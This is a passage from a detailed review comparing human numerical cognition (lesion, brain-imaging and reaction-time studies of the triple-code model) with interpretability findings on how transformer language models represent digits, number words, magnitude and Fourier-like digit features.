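The best contacts for digits and dots included several in the parietal lobe, as the model predicts, and Rockhill and colleagues read their results as support for it. However, the classifier only had to detect that a stimulus was present, not tell a five from a six, and the study included no pictures or sounds other than numbers for comparison. The results for beeps also give reason for doubt, because beeps are as non-symbolic as dots, but the classifier detected them best in the hearing areas of the temporal lobe, where it also detected spoken words best. The 74 contacts that responded in all four formats might belong to a shared number code, or they might respond to anything that catches a patient's attention.

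### What patients lose

Skagenholt and colleagues describe two patients who each had trouble with some number tasks but not others. Dehaene's patient Mr M, who had damage to the right inferior parietal cortex, read digits and number words without effort but had largely lost the ability to tell which of two numbers was larger. He also failed at addition and subtraction. Jefferies, Bateman and Lambon Ralph reported nearly the opposite in a patient with semantic dementia, who could still compare digits and compare clouds of dots but had trouble producing and understanding number words.

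Mr M's case is hard to reconcile with McCloskey's theory, in which reading a number aloud depends on understanding it. But it doesn't clearly show a lost magnitude code, because he could still divide marbles between imaginary people. Some sense of quantity had survived, and his injury may have cut the link between that sense and written numbers.

Single cases like these can mislead, because researchers tend to publish the striking ones. Duricy and colleagues gathered 27 published cases of damage to the left parietal lobe and sorted them by whether the damage included the intraparietal sulcus. Patients with damage there had trouble with approximation significantly more often than the others (p = .003), as the triple-code model predicts. They were not significantly more likely to have trouble with calculation, counting and number order, or transcoding. This is a problem for the stronger view,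 common among the model's supporters, that all other number skills depend on the magnitude code. The transcoding result is also consistent with people being able to turn digits into words without using magnitude.

After studying published cases, the same researchers tested 104 people who had survived a stroke in the left hemisphere (Duricy, Durisko and Fiez, 2025, *Lesion-symptom mapping reveals differential relationships between language and precise versus approximate numeracy*). To measure approximate numeracy, they showed two clouds of dots for three-quarters of a second and asked which had more. To measure precise numeracy, they combined scores for picking out the written numeral that matched a spoken number, writing numbers from dictation, and choosing the answers to sums. They then looked for brain areas where damage was associated with low scores.

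Poor approximation was associated with damage to the intraparietal sulcus and several other areas, but not significantly with the severity of aphasia (loss of language). Poor precise numeracy was associated with aphasia and with damage to language areas, including the left inferior frontal gyrus. This is probably the best evidence in people for two separable kinds of number knowledge. But the approximate task used only dots and the precise tasks used only symbols, so the result could equally reflect separate processing of dots and symbols. Asking the patients to choose the larger of two digits would have helped distinguish between these explanations.

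The side of the damage also seems to matter, which the model did not predict for the magnitude code, since it treats that code as the same for every format. In the patient studies that Faye and colleagues reviewed, people with left-hemisphere damage did worse than healthy controls on 19 of 22 symbolic tasks, compared with 14 of 40 for people with right-hemisphere damage. The pattern reversed for tasks with dots, where people with left-hemisphere damage did worse than controls on 1 of 3 and people with right-hemisphere damage on 5 of 6. The symbolic tasks include arithmetic, which relies on language areas in the left hemisphere, and there were only nine comparisons with dots. Still, Faye and colleagues revised their diagram of the model to allow that the left intraparietal sulcus may favour symbols and the right one dots.

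### One parietal code or several?

In 2009 Cohen Kadosh and Walsh argued in "Numerical representation in the parietal lobes: abstract or not abstract?" against a single abstract code, one that represents seven dots, "seven" and 7 in the same way. They complained that weak experiments can miss differences between formats. Myers and Szücs summarise several other objections that critics have raised. For example, a scanner may be too coarse to separate two neighbouring groups of neurons. And if every format activates the same area during a comparison task, the formats may share only the process of comparing.

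Cohen Kadosh and Walsh also collected cases where format mattered. In one experiment, people judged which of two numbers was printed larger while trying to ignore their values. When the smaller value appears in larger print, people slow down if they have processed the values anyway. Japanese readers slowed down with numbers in Kanji characters but not with numbers spelled out in the Kana script. This shows that format affects how automatically people reach a number's magnitude, but not that the two scripts lead to separate magnitude codes, since a single code with a fast path from Kanji and a slow one from Kana would give the same result.

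Evidence that the parietal response depends on how dots are arranged is harder to explain away. *Spatial Arrangement and Set Size Influence the Coding of Non-symbolic Quantities* reports that, for sets too large to recognise at a glance, randomly scattered dots produced the strongest activity in the intraparietal sulcus and dice patterns the weakest. With dice patterns, activity hardly rose with the number of dots. A purely abstract code for quantity should not be sensitive to arrangement. However, the activity might reflect effort, because people don't need to estimate the number of dots in a familiar dice pattern.

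On the other side, *Tactile to visual number priming in the left intraparietal cortex* cites studies in which the intraparietal sulcus responded more to numbers than to letters or colours, whether people saw or heard the numbers. But the area is also involved in other tasks. In *Quantity without numbers and numbers without quantity in the parietal cortex*, Cappelletti, Muggleton and Walsh (2009) disrupted it with magnetic pulses. People then got worse at choosing the larger of two numbers and equally worse at choosing the larger of "bikini" and "coat". They also got worse at deciding whether a number such as 12.07 was a summer date, which doesn't involve quantity. So the area's response to numbers in every format is weak evidence of a common number code.

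### Training on dots and testing on digits

In a stricter test, researchers train a decoder, a program that uses the pattern of brain activity to predict which number a person saw, on responses to dots alone. They then test it on responses to digits, much like fitting a linear probe on one format and testing it on another.

In *Shared Numerosity Representations Across Formats and Tasks Revealed with 7 Tesla fMRI*, Wilkey, Conrad and colleagues (2020) scanned 39 adults using a stronger magnet than most scanners have, which gives a clearer signal. The participants saw 2, 4, 6 or 8 as either a digit or dots, and the researchers matched the two formats for average area and brightness. Using activity in both parietal lobes, a decoder trained on dots also worked on digits, and one trained on digits worked on dots. Some part of the activity pattern for six dots must therefore recur for the digit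 6.

The shared part may reflect preparation of the same response rather than the number itself. In one of the two tasks, participants pressed a different button for each number, so six dots and the digit 6 called for the same finger. Similarly, two sums in a transformer can look alike near the last layer because both lead to the token 12. Wilkey and colleagues found that patterns carried over to their other task, in which participants used only two buttons to judge whether the number was above or below 5. This makes the buttons a less likely explanation but doesn't completely rule them out.

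Earlier studies of this kind had disagreed. Wilkey and colleagues cite four that found patterns common to symbols and dots and five that found patterns specific to each format. They suspect that small samples and weak signals explain the disagreement. Skagenholt and colleagues report that Bulthé, De Smedt and Op de Beeck found no overlap between the patterns for digits and dots in the intraparietal sulcus.

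Wilkey and colleagues found that people whose parietal patterns carried over better between formats, or between tasks, had lower scores on mathematics tests. This is the opposite of what one might expect if digits got their meaning from the same code as dots. One explanation is that symbols are tied to quantities at first and become less so with practice. *Cortical representations of numbers and nonsymbolic quantities expand and segregate in children* reports that the representations of digits and dots grow more separate between the ages of 5 and 8, which fits this explanation.

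If so, whether people have one magnitude code or several may depend on their age and skill. It may also depend on the size of the numbers, because some of the evidence for common patterns comes mainly from small numbers.

### From digits to words without magnitude

Sasanguie and Reynvoet (2014), in *Adults' Arithmetic Builds on Fast and Automatic Processing of Arabic Digits*, ran an experiment with 52 students that bears on the model's direct route between digits and words. Each student heard a number word while a digit or a group of dots appeared on a screen, and pressed a key for "same" or "different". If they compared magnitudes, they should have been slower to reject a near miss, such as "eight" with a 9, than a distant one, such as "two" with a 9. A third task paired letters with their sounds. The average times, in milliseconds, were:

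| What the students matched | Same | Different, close | Different, far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spoken number and digit | 653 | 659 | 648 |
| Spoken number and dots | 654 | 682 | 632 |
| Speech sound and letter | 663 | 666 | 669 |

With dots, close mismatches took 51 milliseconds longer than distant ones. With digits, the gap was 11 milliseconds and not statistically significant, so the results for digits were more like those for letters than those for dots. The two number tasks used different numbers (1, 2, 8 and 9 for digits, 1 to 4 for dots), but this should have favoured a distance effect for digits, because their distant pairs were seven apart, compared with two for dots.

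This is good evidence for the direct route, but it rests on the absence of an effect, and Cohen Kadosh and Walsh criticized the case for an abstract code for relying on the same kind of evidence. Each of the 12 pairings also appeared five times, so the students may have learned some of them during the experiment.

Students who matched digits to spoken words quickly also tended to score higher in arithmetic (a correlation of −0.36 between response time and score, after controlling for general speed and reasoning). Speed with dots was not significantly linked to arithmetic scores. Arithmetic in educated adults may therefore depend more on fluency with symbols than on the magnitude code.

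Whether a sum is written in digits or words also affects how people say they solve it. Campbell, Parker and Doetzel, in a 2004 study that Myers and Szücs describe, asked people how they had solved simple additions. People reported remembering the answer more often, and working it out less often, when the sums were in digits than when they were in written words. This is a little surprising if people store memorised sums as words. The likeliest reason is that people rarely see sums like "four plus five" in print.

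### Two languages and the verbal code

Lachelin and colleagues proposed in 2024 that bilingual people have two verbal codes for numbers, one per language, which are linked and can influence each other. Göbel, Shiron and colleagues (2026) describe this bilingual triple-code model in *Number comparison in bilinguals is not affected by their second language* and ask which language is active when bilingual people compare two numbers written as digits.

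Researchers used the compatibility effect, in which people choose the larger of 42 and 57 faster than the larger of 47 and 62, because in the second pair the larger number has the smaller units digit. This effect complicates the view that people compare numerals by turning each one into a single quantity, since the units digits should then have no influence on their own. Earlier studies found that the effect is larger in German speakers than in English speakers. German puts the units first, so 42 is "zweiundvierzig", or "two-and-forty". If the order of the spoken words affects a task that contains only digits, people must be activating the words.

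Göbel and colleagues found no significant difference in the compatibility effect between 31 Germans who rarely used English and 30 German-English bilinguals, although they had expected daily use of English to weaken it. In a second experiment, bilinguals described a scene in German or in English just before comparing numbers, and the language they used made no significant difference to the effect.

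These results don't refute the idea of two verbal codes. Nearly all the bilinguals in the first experiment had learned mathematics in German, so their German code may dominate. The groups were also slightly smaller than the 34 per group in the researchers' power calculation, which assumed a difference as large as the one between speakers of two different languages.

In their paper, Göbel and colleagues use "asemantic" for the path from digits to the magnitude code, as opposed to the path that reaches magnitude through words. But Dehaene and Cohen, like Sasanguie and Reynvoet, use the term for the direct path between digits and words.

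### What people offer as a standard

Approximate quantity and exact, verbal number can fail separately in people. This is the safest finding to carry over to transformers, so it makes sense to disable a magnitude direction in a model and check which abilities remain. The direct route from digits to words also has fair support from the matching task and from the lesion cases in which damage to the intraparietal sulcus did not make transcoding problems significantly more common.

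Researchers still dispute whether people use a single magnitude code for every number format. A transformer that represents the size of "seven" and 7 along different directions would therefore not clearly differ from people, and one that uses the same direction for both would match the theory more clearly than it matches the brain. The decoding studies also mostly compare digits with dots. The evidence from people on digits and written words, which are the easiest formats to compare in a language model, comes mainly from reaction times and from scans that show where the brain is active but not which number it represents.

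## Whether models place number words and digits together

Transformers have no reaction times to measure, so researchers looking for a distance effect in them need a substitute. Shah, Marupudi and colleagues (2023), in *Numeric Magnitude Comparison Effects in Large Language Models*, used the similarity between a model's vectors. Their models are very small by today's standards, but Hu and colleagues used the same method in 2026.

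### Similarity in place of reaction time

Shah and colleagues assumed that a model would take longer to tell two numbers apart if its vectors for them were more similar. They tested six models from 2018 and 2019 (T5, BART, RoBERTa, XLNet, BERT and GPT-2), each with 110 to 140 million parameters. Each model received the numbers 1 to 9 as digits, lowercase words ("three") and capitalised words ("Three"). All were single tokens, so tokenization could not distort the comparison.

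At every layer, the researchers computed the cosine similarity between each pair of numbers in the same format. For the distance effect, they averaged the similarities of all pairs the same distance apart, rescaled the averages to run from 0 to 1, and fitted a straight line. For the size effect, they fitted a line to similarity against the smaller number in the pair. For the ratio effect, they fitted a falling exponential curve to similarity against the larger number divided by the smaller. The table gives the average fit (R²) across models and layers, where 1 is a perfect fit.

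| Effect | Digits | Lowercase words | Capitalised words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| Size | 0.84 | 0.60 | 0.52 |
| Ratio | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.79 |

Shah and colleagues concluded that the models showed human-like distance and ratio effects in every format, but a size effect only for digits. In versions with about three times as many parameters, the fit for the size effect in digits dropped to 0.68.

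The distance effect is real, but it looks stronger than it is because averaging hides the scatter among individual pairs and rescaling hides the size of the effect. Similarities that range only from 0.90 to 0.91 can fit a line as well as similarities that range from 0.2 to 0.9.

The size effect has a more basic problem. It concerns pairs with the same gap, but Shah and colleagues, as they describe their calculation, averaged over all pairs with the same smaller number, whatever the gap. If the smaller number is 1, the larger can be anything from 2 to 9, and the average gap is 4.5. If it is 8, the larger can only be 9, and the gap is 1. Suppose similarity starts at $a$ and falls by a fixed amount $b$ for each step of distance. The average similarity for pairs whose smaller number is $m$ is then

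$$a - b\,\frac{10-m}{2}$$

which rises in a straight line with $m$. An evenly spaced number line, with no compression at all, would therefore score a perfect 1. So the good fit for digits doesn't show that the models have a compressed line. The poor fit for words is more informative, because it means that individual pairs of words stray a long way from the neat pattern that appears after averaging by distance.

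The researchers also tested for compression more directly by placing the numbers 1 to 9 along a line so that the distances between them matched the dissimilarities between their vectors as closely as possible. They then correlated the positions with the numbers' logarithms. The average correlation was 0.59 for digits and 0.53 to 0.55 for words. Evenly spaced numbers would give a correlation of about 0.95, so a lack of compression can't explain the low correlations alone. The numbers 2 and 9 were furthest from their expected places. Shah and colleagues suggest that 9 may stand out because of its use in bargain prices.

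The study used similarity in place of reaction time, and none of the models had to choose the larger of two numbers, so it can't show that similar vectors make comparison harder. "Eight" and "nine" may have similar vectors just because people use them in similar sentences. For longer numbers, similarity can also reflect spelling. *What is a Number, That a Large Language Model May Know It?* (2025) points out that a model can treat 911 as a quantity or as a string of characters, and finds a tension between the two in models' judgments of how similar numbers are.

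Shah and colleagues also asked whether the models treat "four" and "4" as the same number, but they only checked whether the three effects were equally strong in each format and never compared "four" with "4" directly. The two formats could show identical distance effects even if their representations lay in unrelated parts of the space.

### Two regions with a similar layout

Sashank Varma, one of Shah's co-authors, returned to the subject in February 2026 with Zhimin Hu and Lanhao Niu. This time they put the numbers in sentences and showed digits and English words in the same plots.

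Hu and colleagues wrote five sentences for each of several tasks. Besides the quantity sentences about apples, they wrote sentences for comparison ("A number bigger than two is three"), arithmetic ("Zero added to three gives three"), order ("The number before four is three") and properties such as parity, or whether a number is odd or even ("The set of odd numbers includes three"). They also used 450 short Wikipedia passages that contained a number, and 900 more into which they inserted numbers at random.

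The four models were BERT, GPT-2, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-Math, a version of Qwen2.5 trained further on mathematics. The researchers took the vector at the number's position from the layer 75% of the way through each model, because earlier work had found stable, meaningful structure in middle-to-late layers. They report detailed results for BERT and Qwen2.5-Math.

In a t-SNE plot of BERT's representations, digits and number words occupied separate regions. The numbers ran in order within each region, and the two arrangements looked alike. The t-SNE method reduces many dimensions to two while keeping close neighbours together, but it doesn't reliably preserve larger distances or angles. The plot is therefore better evidence that the formats are separate than that their layouts match.

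The evidence from Qwen2.5-Math is somewhat better. Hu and colleagues plotted its vectors using principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which the vectors vary most. PCA is a linear projection, so layouts that look parallel in the plot are parallel in the two dimensions shown. Digits and words formed nearly parallel layouts, each in numerical order. However, those two dimensions captured only a limited part of the variation, and digits and words could be arranged quite differently in the rest.

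Hu and colleagues see the separation as evidence against the Platonic representation hypothesis, the idea that neural networks converge on the same representation of reality as they scale. BERT, a small model from 2018, is a weak test of a claim about scale. The sentences may also have made the formats look more separate than they are. In the examples the paper prints, any other number in the sentence has the same format as the measured one. The vector at "three" in "The number before four is three" could therefore carry information about format from "four" as well as from "three".

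### Odd and even numbers

Hu and colleagues drew an axis in Qwen2.5-Math from the average vector for odd numbers to the average for even numbers. Digits and number words separated in the same way along it, with even numbers on one side and odd numbers on the other. This axis met a separate axis for magnitude at 88.8°, almost a right angle. A similar axis for prime and composite numbers met the magnitude axis at 68.8°. The researchers conclude that the model represents parity independently of magnitude but partly mixes primality with magnitude.

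The choice of numbers explains much of this. From 1 to 9, the odd numbers and the even numbers both average 5, so the difference between their average vectors should hardly reflect magnitude. The primes (2, 3, 5 and 7) average 4.25 and the composites (4, 6, 8 and 9) average 6.75, so an axis between those groups will partly align with magnitude. Also, in a space with thousands of dimensions, two randomly chosen directions are usually within about two degrees of perpendicular.

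The formats might also agree simply because the parity sentence about three contains the word "odd", and attention can copy that information to the number whether it is written as "three" or 3. Finding the same separation in sentences that never mention parity would be much stronger evidence that digits and words share a parity feature.

### Three measures of shared geometry

Hu and colleagues calculated three measures to support their main claim that the relations between numbers stay constant in a model, but their positions in the space do not.

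Procrustes analysis gives the misfit between two sets of vectors $X$ and $Y$ as

$$M^2 = \min_{s,\,R,\,t} \lVert s\,XR + \mathbf{1}t^{\top} - Y \rVert^2$$

Here $s$ is the scaling, $R$ the rotation and $t$ the shift. The misfit averaged about 0.010, but rose to between 0.077 and 0.273 when the researchers shuffled the numbers. This comparison matters because any pairing would fit perfectly if all nine numbers were equally far apart.

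Subspace overlap tests whether two sets vary along the same directions. It uses PCA to find the main directions $v_1, \dots, v_k$ of set A, then calculates how much of the variance in set B lies along them:

$$\text{Overlap} = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{k} \mathrm{Var}(X_B\, v_i)}{\mathrm{Var}(X_B)}$$

The result can range from 0 to 1. In Qwen2.5-Math it was usually below 0.2, but it reached 0.36 to 0.42 for the sentences about the next and previous numbers.

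SVCCA (singular vector canonical correlation analysis) tests whether one set predicts the other after a linear transformation. It reduces each set to its main components, then finds the two weighted combinations of components, one from each set, that correlate most strongly. It repeats this for further combinations uncorrelated with the earlier ones and averages the correlations. The averages were typically 0.80 to 0.90, and lower for comparisons involving parity and primality.

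The earlier toy example, with the digit $n$ at $(n, 0)$, can show how the measures differ. Here the number words lie in three different places:

| Position of the word for $n$ | Procrustes misfit | Overlap | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| $(n, 5)$, shifted | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| $(0, n)$, turned | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Scrambled along the second axis | high | 0 | low |

Hu and colleagues found low misfit, low overlap and high correlation, which matches the middle row. But they compared tasks, not formats. For example, they found that a digit has similar relations to the other digits whether it appears in a comparison sentence or an addition sentence. They used digits for most of their analyses, including the overlap and SVCCA figures, and don't report any of the three measures between words and digits.

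The figures also have limits as evidence about tasks. The overlap calculation used a separate vector for each sentence, not an average for each number, so much of the variance may come from the wording of the sentences, which differs between tasks. That alone would lower the overlap, even if the model represented the numbers along the same directions. SVCCA correlations run high by chance when the method has many components to combine and few examples to fit. Each task supplies at most 45 vectors per format (five sentences for each of nine numbers), and Hu and colleagues report no shuffled baseline for SVCCA.

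The only figure they report for both formats is sparseness, which measures how evenly activity spreads across a vector's dimensions. It was 0.137 for digits and 0.156 for words. Two formats can have similar sparseness even if their vectors are otherwise unrelated.

So the case for shared geometry between words and digits rests mainly on plots. The plots don't settle which kind of sharing it is, either. Strictly parallel layouts would match the first row of the toy table, where each word's vector equals the digit's vector plus a constant:

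$$h_{\text{word}}(n) \approx h_{\text{digit}}(n) + c$$

In the first row, the vector $c$ marks the format. Going from 3 to 7 would involve the same change as going from "three" to "seven", so both formats would represent magnitude along the same direction. In the second row, only the distances between numbers within each format match. *Beyond the Readout* (2026) draws the same distinction, and warns that even matching geometry doesn't imply that a model uses the two representations in the same way. Subspace overlap between words and digits would help decide between the two rows, and Hu and colleagues already had the vectors needed to calculate it.

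### Signs of common directions

Fitting a probe on digits and testing it on number words also distinguishes the two cases. The probe fails if the representations of words are rotated relative to those of digits, but if they are only shifted, its answers should be off by a constant at most.

Levy and Geva (2024), in *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, ran a version of this test on Llama 3 8B. Their probes decode digits rather than magnitude. For each digit of a number, a probe maps the vector to an angle on a circle with ten positions, as a Fourier feature with period 10 would. They fitted the probes on numbers written in digits, then applied them unchanged to the words from "zero" to "fifty". Accuracy was highest at layer 14, at 68.6%. They give no baseline for words, but guessing among 51 numbers would succeed about 2% of the time. At least some of the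 directions that encode a number's digits must therefore be the same in both formats. The transfer is incomplete, since the same kind of probe reached about 91% on digits, averaged over all but the earliest layers.

Different ways of writing a number don't always share directions to this extent. When Yuchi and colleagues fitted a single probe on both ordinary and scientific notation in Mistral-7B, it predicted magnitude almost perfectly, with an R² above 0.998. When they fitted a probe on one notation and tested it on the other, the R² was only 0.56 or 0.34, depending on which notation they used for fitting.

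Another test is whether individual neurons respond similarly to number words and digits. Each neuron in an MLP reads the residual stream along a fixed direction, so if it responds to "seventeen" as it does to "17", the two vectors must be alike along that direction. Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026), in *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, measured these responses in 17 open models with 0.6 to 72 billion parameters. They gave each model "The number is" followed by a number from 1 to 40, and recorded one response curve per neuron for digits and one for words.

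Some neurons respond most to numbers in the middle of the range and less to smaller or larger ones. In the Llama, Phi and Mistral models, the correlation between these neurons' two curves was 0.59 to 0.70. For randomly chosen neurons it was 0.30 to 0.51, so much of the agreement isn't specific to number neurons. The difference between number neurons and random ones was large in Phi but modest in Ministral-8B, one of the Mistral models.

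Qwen models generally scored lower, with correlations of 0.38 in Qwen3-8B and 0.01 in Qwen3-14B. Qwen's digit-by-digit tokenizer may contribute, but it can't be the whole explanation, since Qwen2.5-72B also splits numbers this way and scored 0.64.

These results make it unlikely that Llama represents words and digits along entirely separate directions, but they don't show that the two formats converge completely. A correlation doesn't depend on the overall strength of a response, so a neuron could respond half as strongly to every word as to the corresponding digit and still have a correlation of 1.

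### Agreement at some layers and not others

Hu and colleagues took their main measurements at a single depth, but how closely models place number words and digits may depend on the layer. Wu, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *The Semantic Hub Hypothesis*, compared sums such as "5+3" and "five plus three" at every layer of Llama 3. After they subtracted the average similarity of sums that were not translations of each other, the similarity was high in the early and middle layers but fell almost to zero towards the end. If the models that Hu and colleagues studied behave similarly, measuring at 75% depth could show separate regions for formats that were closer together in earlier layers.

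Part of the early similarity is trivial because, as Wu, Yu and colleagues point out, the stored vectors for digits and their English words are already close before any layer processes them. Their comparison of "5+3" with "two plus six" is more informative because the sums have the same value but no number in common. Such pairs were still more similar than pairs with different values.

The same study also examined numbers that the model was about to produce. Given "8=5+", the model should continue with 3. The study used the logit lens, which takes the model's final step, where a vector is turned into probabilities for the next token, and applies it to the vectors at intermediate layers. Although the prompt contained no number words, "three" and "3" had similar probabilities until around layer 25, after which the digit dominated.

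### Comparing whole patterns and features

*Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers* (2025) compared models using representational similarity analysis, which measures how similar every pair of items is within each model and then correlates those similarities between models. The stored vectors for number tokens agreed more closely across models than those for randomly chosen word pieces. The same method could compare the digits 1 to 9 with the words "one" to "nine" inside a single model, and a random sample of other words would provide the baseline that Hu and colleagues lack.

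Sparse autoencoders, which are second networks that break a model's vector down into a few active features from a dictionary of thousands, allow a finer comparison. In *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize*, Karne (2026) used them on Gemma-3-27B, an open model from Google, to compare 300 sentences across languages and scripts. The test used Serbian because people write it in both the Latin and Cyrillic alphabets, so the script can change while every word stays the same.

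Karne divided the number of features active for both versions of a sentence by the number active for at least one. The average overlaps were:

| What changed | Overlap |
|---|---|
| Script only (Serbian Latin and Cyrillic) | 0.73 |
| Wording only (English and an English paraphrase) | 0.63 |
| Language only (Serbian and Russian, both in Cyrillic) | 0.50 |
| All three (English and a Russian paraphrase) | 0.39 |
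| All three, with an unrelated Russian sentence | 0.13 |

Nobody seems to have published a similar measurement for number words and digits. The overlap might be high, because going from "7" to "seven" changes the symbols but not the meaning, much as a change of script does. But the Serbian result may not carry over to numbers. The two Serbian alphabets correspond letter by letter, while nothing in the shape of "7" corresponds to the letters of "seven", and Karne's sentences were ordinary prose, not tests of number.

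Such a study would have to test each feature on both number words and digits instead of relying on its label. Researchers usually have another language model write these labels from examples that activate the feature. Karne found that features with labels describing a sentence's content failed to respond to the same content in Serbian up to four times as often as in an English paraphrase. A feature labelled "the number seven" might likewise respond to "7" but rarely to "seven".

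## Whether models hold a magnitude apart from the digits

Levy and Geva trained probes to decode the decimal digits of numbers written as numerals. When they applied these probes to number words, they could decode about two-thirds of the words from "zero" to "fifty" at the best layer. This suggests that "forty-seven" and 47 share features such as "ends in 7", but it doesn't show whether they also share a representation of size. The triple-code model distinguishes the two kinds of representation. A magnitude code places 47 closer to 48 than to 97, while a code for written digits makes 47 equally similar to both, because it shares one digit with each.

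Researchers have described transformers' number vectors in several ways that can all be true of the same vector, even though they look incompatible. Some find a line along which numbers run from small to large. Others find a circle for each decimal digit, or Fourier features with periods such as 2, 5 and 10.

### The number 47 on a line and on circles

A Fourier feature with period $T$ places the number $n$ at the angle

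$$\theta_T(n) = 360^\circ \times \frac{n \bmod T}{T}$$

where $n \bmod T$ is the remainder when $n$ is divided by $T$. The table gives these angles for 47 and some other numbers, along with each number's position on a logarithmic line.

| Number | Period 2 | Period 5 | Period 10 | Period 100 | $\log_2 n$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 46 | 0° | 72° | 216° | 165.6° | 5.52 |
| 47 | 180° | 144° | 252° | 169.2° | 5.55 |
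| 48 | 0° | 216° | 288° | 172.8° | 5.58 |
| 57 | 180° | 144° | 252° | 205.2° | 5.83 |
| 147 | 180° | 144° | 252° | 169.2° | 7.20 |

On the period-10 circle, 47 and 57 land on the same point, while 48 is 36° away. The period-2 circle puts 47 opposite both of its neighbours. On the logarithmic line, 46 and 48 are closest to 47, as they would be in a magnitude code. The period-100 circle resembles a magnitude code over short distances, since 48 is only 3.6° from 47. But it repeats every 100, so 147 matches 47 on all four circles, and a model with only the circles could not tell the two numbers apart.

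Levy and Geva describe a slightly different representation, with one ten-position circle for each decimal place. Their units circle is the same as the period-10 feature. Their tens circle puts every number from 40 to 49 at 144°, whereas the period-100 feature moves steadily from 144° to 176.4° over the same range. A digit circle also makes 9 and 0 neighbours, so on the units circle 49 is as close to 40 as to 48, which would not happen in any magnitude code.

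To see how a line and a circle can coexist, take a vector with three coordinates:

$$v(n) = \left(a\log_2 n,\;\; b\cos\frac{2\pi n}{10},\;\; b\sin\frac{2\pi n}{10}\right)$$

A linear probe can recover the size from the first coordinate, and a circular probe can recover the last digit from the other two. Neither result counts against the other. The overall distance between two numbers, however, depends on how large $a$ and $b$ are:

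$$\lVert v(m)-v(n)\rVert^2 = a^2\left(\log_2\frac{m}{n}\right)^2 + 4b^2\sin^2\frac{\pi(m-n)}{10}$$

Suppose a model represents a number $n$ as the vector $(a\log_2 n,\ b\cos(2\pi n/10),\ b\sin(2\pi n/10))$, where $a$ scales the magnitude and $b$ scales the last digit. If $a$ and $b$ are both 1, then 47 is 0.62 from 48 and only 0.28 from 57, so the vectors seem to encode digits. If $a$ is 10 and $b$ is still 1, the distances are 0.69 and 2.78, and the vectors seem to encode magnitude. Distances depend mostly on whichever property takes up most of the vector, while probes test which properties can be computed from it. Much of the apparent disagreement in this literature comes from comparing distance results with probe results.

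### Evidence for a line of values

In *Language Models Encode the Value of Numbers Linearly*, Zhu, Dai and Sui (2024) fitted linear probes to the activations of Mistral-7B and two Llama 2 models on addition questions with numbers of 2 to 10 digits. The probes' predictions correlated strongly with the true values at every layer, but fewer than half came within 1% of the true value. A probe with an extra, non-linear layer did no better.

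"Linearly" in the title of Zhu and colleagues' paper means that their probes recover the base-2 logarithm of each number with a linear formula. Cacioli (2026), in *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations*, presents this result as evidence for evenly spaced values, in conflict with a 2025 study by AlQuabeh and colleagues that found logarithmic spacing. The two results don't really conflict, because Zhu and colleagues fitted the logarithm in all their experiments.

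A strong correlation is also easy to get when the numbers differ so much in length. If the numbers are spread evenly within each length, a probe that detected only the number of digits would reach an R² of about 0.99. Zhu and colleagues saw nearly this pattern in the first layer of Llama 2 7B, where the predictions fell into horizontal bands, one for each length. By layer 10 the bands had become a nearly straight diagonal line, so the model had added finer information about value. The predictions became noisier again in the late layers.

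Cacioli used a narrower range, from 1 to 1,000. He put 26 numbers, written as digits, into five sentences such as "The number 47 is a quantity", then tested whether the distances between their vectors followed the differences between the numbers or between their logarithms. He registered the analysis before collecting data. In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, logarithmic differences explained 83 to 88% of the variation in distance at the best layers, and plain differences explained 14 to 32%. Logarithmic differences fit the distances better at every layer in the second half of Llama and Mistral. They also fit better in a Qwen model, though the fit was weaker.

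Cacioli checked whether the line merely tracks how common each number is by choosing 26 nouns that matched the numbers in probability. The distances between the nouns followed their meanings and had little to do with frequency, which makes it less likely that frequency alone explains the line.

His choice of numbers is a bigger problem. Of the 17 values from 10 upwards, 16 end in zero and the other is 15. Those 16 all sit at the same point on a period-10 circle, so he could hardly have detected such a circle. Cacioli planned to check separately for periodic features only if the logarithmic and related models fitted badly. They fitted well, so he never ran the check. But a good fit to the logarithm doesn't rule out circles, as the three-coordinate vector shows. His control for written form measured only the number of digits, not which digits they were.

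Within those limits, there is solid evidence that three model families arrange round numbers by size, with smaller gaps between larger numbers, much as the classic theory supposes people do.

### Evidence for the digits

Levy and Geva fitted their probes on 1,800 numbers up to 2,000 and tested them on the other 200. The base-10 probes recovered every digit of a number 92% of the time in Mistral-7B and 91% of the time in Llama 3 8B. They also probed for each number's digits in other bases. Accuracy in base 5 was 67% in Llama and 72% in Mistral, and in the rest it was below 20%. The result can't be a side effect of splitting numbers into digits, because Llama 3 has a single token for every number up to 999.

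When Levy and Geva treated each number as a whole, as one of 2,000 positions on a circle, the probe identified the right number less than 1% of the time. They take this as evidence that models represent digits rather than values, but it only counts against an exact value. Neighbouring numbers on that circle are 0.18° apart, so a code that was reliably correct to within 2% would fail this test almost every time, and so would people's magnitude code. Levy and Geva acknowledge that a model may hold several redundant representations at once.

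Models' mistakes are more informative. When Llama 3 8B added seven numbers, most of its wrong answers were off by an exact multiple of 10 or 100. For sums of four to eight numbers, about 80% of the wrong answers had only one wrong digit. If the true total is 833, the model is more likely to give 633 or 823 than 831, whereas a model that added noisy magnitudes would mostly be off by a small amount. GPT-4o, a larger model from OpenAI, showed the same pattern of errors on sums of 15 numbers.

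Fourier features also seem to support a digit code, but researchers have sometimes inferred too much from them. Researchers find these features by treating each coordinate of the stored vectors for 0 to 999 as a wave and measuring how strongly it repeats at each period. A spike at period 10 means that a pattern recurs every ten numbers. Cacioli cites a 2025 study by Kadlčík and colleagues in which different model families converged on similar wave-like representations. In *Convergent Evolution*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found spikes at periods 2, 5 and 10 in every trained model they examined, including older word-vector methods that aren't transformers. The same spikes appear without any model, in a simple count of how often each number occurs in text. A likely reason is that people write round numbers more often than others.

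So a spike doesn't show that a model can separate numbers by their last digit. Suppose a model stores the numbers from 0 to 99 on a single line, at

$$e(n) = r + Bm$$

where $r$ is the last digit and $m$ is the number of tens. If $B$ is 0.01, every number ending in 7 lies between 7 and 7.09, and a probe can easily pick them out. If $B$ is 1, then 47 and 38 both land at 11. The average position for each last digit is still just as far from the others, so the spike at period 10 is as tall as before, but no probe can tell 47 from 38.

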